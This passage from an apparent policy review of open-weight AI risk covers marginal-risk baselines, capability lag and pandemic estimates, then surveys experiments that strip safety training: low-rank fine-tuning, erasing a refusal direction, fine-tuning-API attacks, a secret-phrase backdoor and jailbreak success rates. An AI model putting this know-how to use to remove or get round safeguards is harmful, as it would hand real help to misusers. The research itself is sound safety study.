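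| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, layer their protections and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take down known images |
| Evidence that open models add risk | None known in early 2024 | Vast numbers of images, and models tuned to depict a particular person |
| Ease of new defences | AI also helps defenders find flaws | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop, though platforms can remove specialised versions |
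| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk for software flaws but considerable risk for sexual images. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review cited earlier, likewise mentions several studies linking the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion to a significant increase in these images and in child sexual abuse material.

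Stable Diffusion is evidence against the claim that a weak model is harmless however its developer publishes it. The model is weak by the standards of frontier AI, yet its release did harm that a company hosting it could have limited with filters. Supporters of the capability thesis can fairly reply that it was strong at what mattered, making convincing pictures of people. But that means a model can be called weak or strong only in relation to a specific threat.

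The conclusion about software flaws no longer holds. In September 2026, an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues), found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help. An estimate of marginal risk applies only to the models and defences that existed at the time.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six incomplete. Four of the seven, on targeted phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence of marginal risk. The cyberattack study was the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues discussed above. The biological weapons study found that an open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but did not establish how much risk already existed without it. Much of that information was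 on the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. A lack of evidence that open models add risk also doesn't show that they add none. Their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or count what society loses if a developer withholds a model, and it covers only threats that somebody has thought of.

### How the baseline changes the answer

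Suppose researchers ask beginners to attempt a harmful task. With web search alone, 5 per cent succeed, and with the best open-weight model already available, 12 per cent do. A developer wants to release the weights of a new model that would raise the success rate to 15 per cent. The developer could instead offer the model through an API. If attackers got past its safeguards one time in ten and otherwise fell back on web search, their success rate would be 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 per cent.

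| Baseline | Success rate without the release | Points added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | 10 |
| The same model, closed, with safeguards on | 6% | 9 |
| Best existing open-weight model | 12% | 3 |

A developer deciding today whether to publish should compare the release with everything misusers can already get, which gives a difference of 3 points. A government that wants to know the combined effect of open-weight models should compare them with web search. Comparing the release with the same model behind an API isolates the effect of publishing it. That effect is the gap between H(c, open) and H(c, closed), which the release and capability theses disagree about. The calculation here leaves out the other open models that an attacker blocked by the API could use. Including them would narrow the gap to about 3 points.

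The comparison with a closed model depends heavily on its safeguards. If attackers got past them half the time, they would succeed in 10 per cent of attempts and the release would add only 5 percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed models are safe. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never got past those of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the tests covered only some of the attacks a determined person might try. Still, they show why an open model can add risk even when stronger closed models exist.

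Other people's recklessness lowers the marginal risk of a release only when one source of danger can replace another, as when two models would give the same criminal the same help. Some people reject marginal risk altogether. The post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems because others are building them too. It compares a developer to a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a pandemic. But the laboratory's marginal risk would still be high, even if others were just as dangerous. If ten such laboratories already exist and their accidents are independent, the monthly chance of at least one pandemic is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent. An eleventh raises it to 10.5 per cent, an increase of almost a full percentage point.

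### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The comparison with closed models changes from month to month, so several groups track how many months the best open-weight model is behind the best closed one. Their estimates of this capability lag range from about two months to ten, largely because they measure different things.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at hacking and estimated the lag at four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, a lag of four months.

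AISI also tested models on a simulated attack through a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than its figures.

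The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index. Lee and Barry used a cybersecurity version of it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The lag of six to seven months is counted from the release of those two GPT models to October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August. Counted to August, the lag is four to five months, which agrees with AISI's estimate. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests.

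Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The best open model in December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so a figure taken on release day gives the lag at its shortest.

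The measured lag also depends on the subject of the tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall lag of about four months in May 2026, but about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Whether developers can see the tests in advance matters too. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers have tuned open models to the public tests. All these figures count from the day a company launched its closed model. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind what those companies can do internally.

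A four-month lag can also mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast closed models are improving. The overall lag that Epoch reported in May amounted to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April.

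### What a lag gives defenders

During the lag, defenders can use a closed model to prepare for open models that can do the same. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. By September, the open model GLM-5.3 could build the same kind of attacks as Mythos Preview.

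The warning is useful only if someone repairs each flaw and everyone who runs the software installs the repair. The closed model's safeguards also have to work, or attackers will have its abilities during the lag too. A few months' warning would do less good in biology, since a new vaccine or a national system for screening DNA orders takes longer to organise than a software update.

Capability lag is different from the delay one developer could cause by withholding a model. If Moonshot had never published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the public would still have had Amazon's Ergo by December. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier and Kimi 93 days behind. Withholding Kimi would therefore have lengthened the overall lag by at most 84 days, and by less if another open model fell between the two. This is the marginal effect of a single release when several companies publish models of similar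 strength. The combined effect of their releases is much larger, because without them the public would have no recent open model.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than 5 percentage points to the success rate of the best existing open model. If the rate starts at 10 per cent and ten successive releases add 4 points each, every release passes and the rate ends at 50 per cent. A developer whose model would fail by adding all 40 points at once could pass by publishing it as ten successive versions.

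The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" problem. It is worse for open weights, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models once the total risk looks too high. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open-weight release by how much risk it adds to the previous one, a practice it calls a slippery slope. Under such a rule, each release raises the baseline for the next, even without the imitation or lobbying that the precedents in the previous section depend on.

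Competition can produce the same effect. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took competitors' models into account. If a competitor releases a similar model with weaker protections, such a company may relax its own, on the grounds that doing so adds little to the total risk. OpenAI promises to announce any such change publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

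Williams and colleagues doubt that the total risk would stay the same. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, and someone may be able to do more damage with two models together than with either alone. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. A company may also overestimate a competitor's model or fail to notice its protections.

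One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen, contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If the regulator in the example allowed a total increase of 15 points over the original 10 per cent, the first three releases would pass, raising the rate to 22 per cent. The fourth would fail because it would raise the rate to 26 per cent, above the limit of 25.

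An increase is also easier to detect against a fixed baseline. A trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance, the usual statistical standard, of detecting a rise from 10 to 14 per cent. A trial with 50 people in each group could easily miss it, and ten such trials in a row could each find no significant increase. Detecting the whole rise from 10 to 50 per cent takes about 20 people per group.

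But as a fixed baseline ages, it becomes less relevant to the choice a developer faces. If a foreign company has already published a model with a 30 per cent success rate, blocking one with 26 per cent protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of its other capabilities. The comparison group also becomes harder to assemble, because researchers would need people who work as they did in 2023, and search results and reference sites now contain a lot of AI-written text.

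Regulators could instead set an absolute limit on the probability of a disaster, whatever its cause. This stops risk from drifting upward, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and then estimate the total. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are too rare for the total to be easy to estimate, which is why companies turned to marginal risk. A limit on the total also favours whoever publishes first, since early releases use up the acceptable risk.

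The framework by Tse and colleagues combines the two approaches. It sets red lines that no release may cross, but it also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier, and models well below the frontier get only light checks. As the frontier advances, a model of any given strength will eventually get only light checks, even if it can still help someone attack a hospital's computers. The red lines then have to prevent its release, but they can do so only if somebody tests thoroughly whether the model crosses them.

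Reporting both figures is probably the most useful approach. The increase over a fixed baseline shows whether the total has become too high, and the increase over existing models shows whether blocking this particular release would help. When the total is too high but blocking the release would achieve little, the remedy is faster software repairs or better screening of DNA orders. Alaga and Chen similarly recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that companies still have no common baseline, so two of them can report different marginal risks for the same model.

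### An estimate for pandemics

Few people have estimated how many deaths an open-weight release would add. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did so in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, after Anthropic said in May 2025 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if no such model had open weights and closed models had good safeguards.

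The calculation multiplies the added chance of a pandemic by the number of people it would kill. Greenblatt takes COVID-19 as typical, with about 30 million deaths, and puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". At exactly 0.1 per cent, the result is 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size would require an added chance of about 0.33 per cent, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. A small chance of something much deadlier than COVID-19 could also explain the difference, since Greenblatt notes that the worst cases account for much of the expected harm. Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million to allow for wider economic damage, so 100,000 deaths a year are equivalent to an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

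| Added chance of a pandemic per year | Expected deaths per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 | $3 billion to $30 billion |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |
| 0.33% | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 1% | 300,000 | $300 billion to $3 trillion |

The added chance is by far the weakest input. It is roughly the number of extra serious attempts each year multiplied by the chance that each one starts a pandemic, and nobody has good data on either number. One attempt every three years with a 1 per cent chance of success would give 0.33 per cent a year, and so would ten attempts a year with a one in 3,000 chance each. Greenblatt says that relevant experts hold similar views, but admits that the estimate depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are even slightly competent.

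One commenter thought 0.1 per cent was too low. Another thought it was too high, because terrorists already neglect many cheap ways to kill large numbers of people, which suggests that very few want to maximise deaths. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially, but thought a handful of attempts would be enough to support such a low probability. Publicity could also lead to more attempts, much as news of one mass shooting may inspire others.

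Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, leaving 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths. Much better screening by companies that make DNA to order might remove most of the risk. The baseline matters just as much, because a second open model adds very little risk if an equally capable one is already available. In that case, the estimate of 100,000 deaths applies to the group of models rather than to each release.

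At the central estimate, Greenblatt doubts that the everyday benefits of open weights outweigh the harm. To do so, they would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent more than the same models would behind an API. Özcan and colleagues quoted a higher figure, 2.2 per cent, for open-source software, but it covers that software's whole contribution, not just the part due to openness.

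Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because open weights make the public more aware of what AI can do and help outside researchers study how to stop future AI systems from escaping human control. Greenblatt considers this a much larger danger, with a probability of about 30 per cent. Greenblatt puts the expected number of deaths from AI, mostly from loss of control, at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A release would need to reduce that number by only one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths.

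The larger danger is so much greater than the smaller one that even a tiny effect on it decides whether a release is harmful overall, and nobody can measure an effect that small. If open weights instead increased the larger danger by the same tiny fraction, for example by helping more people build powerful AI, the harm from a release would double. A commenter also argued that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and preferred small ones, which reach dangerous abilities later. Greenblatt accepted that further large open models might hardly matter for research. For these reasons, Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases. Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

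### Waiting for a small disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, also declines to campaign against open weights, but for a political reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he argues that societies resist preparing for a disaster but react strongly after the first small one, so campaigners should use their influence to push for preventive measures only when waiting for a small disaster would be too late. In his view, an AI takeover meets this condition because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking does not meet it, because if hacking became severe, governments would restrict open models long before the internet collapsed.

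Biological attacks are the harder case. Alexander notes that the median biological attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign of this might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. Alexander expects governments to panic at that point and ban open weights.

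This contradicts Greenblatt's estimate less directly than it may seem. If the added chance of a pandemic is 0.33 per cent a year, more than 99 years in 100 pass without one, so the median number of extra pandemic deaths in a year is also zero. Greenblatt's 100,000 is an average, and rare, enormous events account for nearly all of it. The real disagreement is over whether a small attack would come first and give a warning.

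Alexander acknowledges the main objection, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts with AI help occurred at random about once a year, the chance of no attempt in that interval would be about 37 per cent if it lasted a year and about 61 per cent if it lasted six months. Alexander replies that AI would make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that the hacking alone would probably get people's attention. The reply about hacking is stronger because attacks on computers happen constantly, but a government alarmed by hacking might respond only with rules about hacking.

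Alexander also counts on closed models staying about six months ahead, so that a takeover threat would appear in them before open models pose one. Most of the overall gaps given above are shorter than that, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released. A ban would not remove models that are already public, so a small disaster would be a useful warning only if those models could not cause a large one.

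## Experiments that remove safety training

How much harm a public model can do depends partly on whether it refuses dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can train those refusals away. In 2023, researchers did this to one of the best open-weight models of the time for less than $200. A year later it cost a few dollars. The measurements mostly agree, but people draw very different conclusions from them about publishing weights.

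### Why safety training is easy to undo

A language model learns most of what it knows in the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of fragments of text. Safety training comes later, is far shorter, and doesn't delete the chemistry or programming knowledge needed to fully answer a harmful request. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. So a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still have the explanation in its weights.

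Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only needs to change how the model responds to questions about poisons, without teaching it anything new about them. Studies of what safety training does inside a model support this. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites one in which training against toxic language taught the model to bypass its ability to produce such language but didn't remove that ability. Another traced safety behaviour to about 3 per cent of a model's parameters.

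### How few numbers have to change

A model's weights are numbers arranged in large grids called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. Low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less computing power and that companies routinely use to customise models, leaves the original matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction to it. For an input x, the model then calculates Wx + BAx instead of Wx. The matrix A reduces the input to a short list of r numbers, where r is called the rank, and B expands that list back to full length.

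If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows of 4096 numbers and B has 4096 rows of 16. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 in total, or 0.78 per cent as many as W contains.

| Rank | Numbers trained | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

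For a square matrix with n rows the share is 2r/n, so at a given rank it shrinks as models get wider.

Most of the saving is in memory. During training, a computer must keep extra information about every number it adjusts, and here it adjusts very few. It can also store the frozen weights less precisely. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) puts the memory needed for a model with 70 billion parameters at 70 to 80 gigabytes with one byte per parameter, and at least 35 with half a byte. Either amount can fit on a single data-centre chip.

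Once made, the changes that remove a model's safety training are easy to share. *Badllama 3* (2024), a study of Meta's Llama 3, describes a file of such changes that takes up less than 100 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the smaller of the two models studied. Any user can apply the file to their own copy of the model.

### The experiments of 2023

Three teams published the founding results in October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the open-weight Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's servers. They trained each model on 10 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 new harmful requests, had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, and measured the share that got the worst score.

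Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, did something similar to eight open-weight models from five organisations. They tested the models with 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware that were not in the training examples. Lermen and colleagues altered the largest Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that was the most capable open-weight model when Meta published it. They wrote 783 test questions in seven categories of misuse. The original model refused 744 of them (95 per cent), and the altered one refused 5 (0.6 per cent).

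| Experiment | Model | Effort | Harmful or compliant answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10 examples, under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 10 examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 100 examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | 100 examples, one hour on one chip | 0 to 25.5% | 98 to 99.5% |
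| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion | One chip, under $200 | 5% | 99.4% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers, while the others counted any answer that wasn't a refusal. Even so, removing safety training clearly took far fewer examples than adding it. *Shadow Alignment* reports that Meta used about 100,000 examples to make Llama 2 safe. Training the 13-billion-parameter version on 50 examples raised its violation rate from zero to 93 per cent, and 100 examples raised it to 99.5 per cent.

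Yang and colleagues trained only in English, but the altered Llama 2 also complied with 98.5 per cent of the same questions in Chinese and 92.5 per cent in French. It seems to have learned to comply in general, as one would expect if refusal is a single learned behaviour that covers many subjects.

Qi and colleagues also found that people can damage safety training by accident. They fine-tuned both models on collections of harmless instructions of the kind a business might use. The share of harmful answers rose from about 5 per cent to between 24 and 32 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent for Llama 2. They suggest that fine-tuning may erase some of the earlier safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful works against training it to refuse. They give the example of a company that builds a tutoring chatbot for high-school students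 and assumes, without checking, that the original safety training still holds.

### Refusal as a direction

In June 2024 a fourth team found a way to remove refusals without fine-tuning (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). At each layer, a model represents the text it has read so far as a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The team averaged these points over many harmful requests and, separately, over many harmless ones. How far a point lies along the direction from one average to the other indicates how strongly the model is inclined to refuse.

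In two dimensions, if the refusal direction is the horizontal axis and a request puts the model at the point (3, 4), erasing that direction moves the point to (0, 4) and leaves the rest of the information, here the 4, unchanged. In general, erasing a direction r of length 1 moves a point x to x − (r·x)r.

When the experimenters erased the direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it to harmless requests, the models refused those too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both results held in all 13 open-weight models they tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A small permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction every time the model runs. The edit needed no examples of harmful answers, and for a 70-billion-parameter model it cost less than $5 in computing.

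The edit worked better on some models than on others. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen model with 72 billion parameters complied 78 per cent of the time. The edited Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters complied 62.9 per cent of the time, but only 4.4 per cent when each conversation began with Meta's standard safety instructions. The 62.9 per cent figure is the relevant one, because someone running their own copy can leave the instructions out.

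*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each rather than a single direction for all of them. Erasing a direction left some components of refusal in place. But pushing the model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused, which helps explain why a crude edit works so well.

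By then the older method had become cheaper too. *Badllama 3* estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of hours of chip time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. In its experiments, removal cost under $0.50 for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and under $2.50 for the one with 70 billion.

### Results on newer models

OpenAI ran this experiment on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the 120-billion-parameter version further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its score on a test of difficult science questions held up. The model had already received OpenAI's latest safety training, so two years of progress since Llama 2 had not made refusals hard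 to remove for a team with OpenAI's resources.

In November 2026, Young examined whether refusals have become harder to remove for everyone else. The developer of one editing method had reported that abliteration, the simple approach of erasing a direction, increasingly failed on recent models. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models, including releases from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, and gave every method the same limited number of attempts. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

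The results varied between pairs of older and newer models. After methods that erase directions, the newer model kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one. After a more flexible method, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only one increase, in the OLMo family, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs under both of Young's statistical models. The apparent increase in the Gemma pair came from requests for malicious code, and on the public test questions the newer model kept less refusal than the older one.

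These results show what a fixed, modest effort achieves, so even the more resistant models might lose their safety training to somebody who kept trying. Developers have also tried to build in resistance deliberately, and some of those attempts have succeeded while others have failed.

The models in Young's comparison have at most 32 billion parameters, and none of the experiments described here used a model as large as GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights alone occupy about 377 gigabytes and need five 80-gigabyte chips. Tse and colleagues stress the expertise and computing power needed to fine-tune models of this size. But erasing a direction takes little more hardware than running the model, so the edit is probably not much of an extra barrier for anyone who can already run GLM-5.2.

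Many studies count refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that agrees poorly with human judgement. In one informal comparison that Young cites, it found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. An edited model can learn to avoid the stock phrases and still give no real help. The drop from 95 to 0.6 per cent is more reliable than most such results, because Lermen and colleagues also had a person read all the altered model's answers.

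### Does removal cost ability?

Removing safety training usually lowers scores on general tests very little, if at all. The altered Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.63 on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, against 0.62 for the original. The 13-billion-parameter version altered by Yang and colleagues averaged 55.1 across six tests, down from 55.8. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues measured a drop of a tenth of a point on MMLU.

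They did find a consistent fall of 1 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Many of its questions involve conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that edited models also became more optimistic in a betting task where refusal wasn't an issue. A Gemma model bet on a rise more often by 12.2 percentage points, and a Qwen model by 7.4. The same edit made Gemma sound less confident and Qwen sound more confident. These changes could matter to somebody who uses an edited model to make decisions, but they would hardly stop somebody who wants instructions for malware.

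General tests can't show whether the newly compliant model is good at the harmful task. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, edited models agreed to insert flaws into software, but their success rate depended on model size.

### Does removal make a safe model dangerous?

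The most direct interpretation of these experiments is that releasing the weights adds danger. Lermen and colleagues conclude that safety training does not effectively prevent misuse once the weights are public. They note that fine-tuning costs orders of magnitude less than building a model from scratch, so many more people could produce a harmful model.

The share of harmful requests that produce real help is the share the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are useful. In the Llama 2 experiment, the share answered rose from 5 per cent to 99.4 per cent. If half the answers were useful, the share of requests producing real help would have risen from 2.5 per cent to almost 50 per cent, but it would have stayed at zero if none were.

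Removing safety training is dangerous only if the model is already able to help cause harm, and models in 2023 had little of that ability. Lermen and colleagues describe the misuse risk from models of that time as limited and warn about future ones instead. Their experiment is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but it does little to show that removing them made Llama 2 a threat.

The original model wasn't very safe either. On another set of questions, a simple change to the prompt cut the Llama 2 models' refusals to between 35 and 55 per cent without changing the weights. Compared with that baseline, fine-tuning at most roughly doubled the number of answers. Arditi and colleagues similarly thought their own discovery did not substantially alter the risk of open releases, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

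### Should developers judge a model without its safeguards?

If removing refusals adds little ability and costs a few dollars, it makes sense to judge an open-weight model as though it had none. Wallace and colleagues say a key flaw of earlier assessments is that they covered only the version the developer released. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its ability. After training that removed refusals and improved its biology, it did better than human experts on the same questions.

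This view is widely accepted in principle. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a developer should test for the changes a malicious user could feasibly make, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for assessing open weights under malicious fine-tuning. But when Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release.

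The experiments support this position better than the first one, but they don't support the stronger claim that tampering merely reveals what the weights already contain. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the loss of refusals and partly to real improvement from the extra training. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a budget of perhaps millions of dollars, none of which is needed to remove refusals. A developer who only removes the refusals and repeats the tests will learn what an ordinary attacker could get from the model, but may underestimate what a well-funded one could.

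Most users have no wish to alter a model, and safeguards can still help them. A user in distress or a student with a tutoring app may be better off if the model declines certain requests. The accidental damage to safeguards that Qi and colleagues measured would not matter if refusals were worthless. Safety training should therefore count for something in an estimate of accidents, but for almost nothing in an estimate of deliberate misuse.

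All this supports the capability thesis only in part, because a closed model of the same ability can keep its safeguards.

### Are closed models any safer?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that closed models often aren't protected from the removal of safety training either, since attackers can fine-tune any model whose provider sells fine-tuning. Restricting open weights would then block one route without fixing the underlying weakness. The 2023 results fit this argument. After fine-tuning on ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo was more harmful than Llama 2, and the attack was carried out entirely through OpenAI's own service.

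*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* makes the usual reply that a closed provider can detect such an attack and revoke access. But in 2023, as far as Qi and colleagues could tell, none of their training examples set off OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-4 recognised all 100 of the openly harmful examples, so a better filter was possible. However, the team also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful and trained the model to be obedient. No filter they tried caught these, and training on them raised the share of harmful answers from zero to 87.3 per cent.

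Testing the customer's finished model can miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained a model to give harmful answers only when a request contained a secret phrase. It answered harmfully to 4.2 per cent of test requests without the phrase, close to the original model's 1.8 per cent, and to 63.3 per cent of those with it.

A provider can add safety examples to the data a customer supplies, a defence that nobody can impose on someone who downloads the weights. When the team mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones, the share of harmful answers fell from 91.8 to 23 per cent, which is still far worse than the original model. The team also told OpenAI about the attack before publishing, so the company could change its service for every customer. Meta had no comparable way to protect the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

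Jailbreaks get past safeguards through the wording of a request, so they need no fine-tuning service, but they are less effective than editing the weights. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded in tests by Arditi and colleagues. The jailbreak in these tests was an automated method that repeatedly rewrote each request.

| Model | No attack | Rewritten requests | Edited weights |
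|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0% | 7.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0% | 7.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7.0% | 58.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 8.5% | 54.5% | 79.2% |

The tests in the first two columns used the developer's standard instructions, which a host would keep. Those in the last column omitted them, as a downloader could. All four models are open-weight, so they are only proxies for closed models, and they were tested without filters. Even so, the advantage of having the weights ranges from modest for Qwen to enormous for Llama 2.

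A successful jailbreak may also make a model's answers worse. Young cites a study in which researchers trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects, so that they could check the answers safely. Jailbreaking the models then reduced their accuracy by up to 92 per cent. A closed model that its own developer has trained never to refuse therefore gives an upper limit on what a jailbreaker could get. Wallace and colleagues compared such a version of OpenAI's o3 with their altered gpt-oss, and o3 did better on most tests. In that case, a perfect jailbreak of the closed model would have been more useful to a misuser than the open weights.

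Few jailbreaks are perfect, and a long project needs many of them. Suppose each harmful request to a closed service carries a 5 per cent chance that the provider notices and closes the account. A task that takes 50 such requests then has only about an 8 per cent chance of being finished on one account (0.95^50). Someone with an altered open-weight model can make any number of requests in private. The calculation assumes that the chances are independent and that opening a new account is hard, which isn't true of every service.

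Publishing weights therefore helps misusers most when the closed alternative is as well defended as Claude was in Anthropic's tests. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model with few checks gives misusers much of the same help, though it can still shut the service down.

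## Experiments in making weights resist tampering

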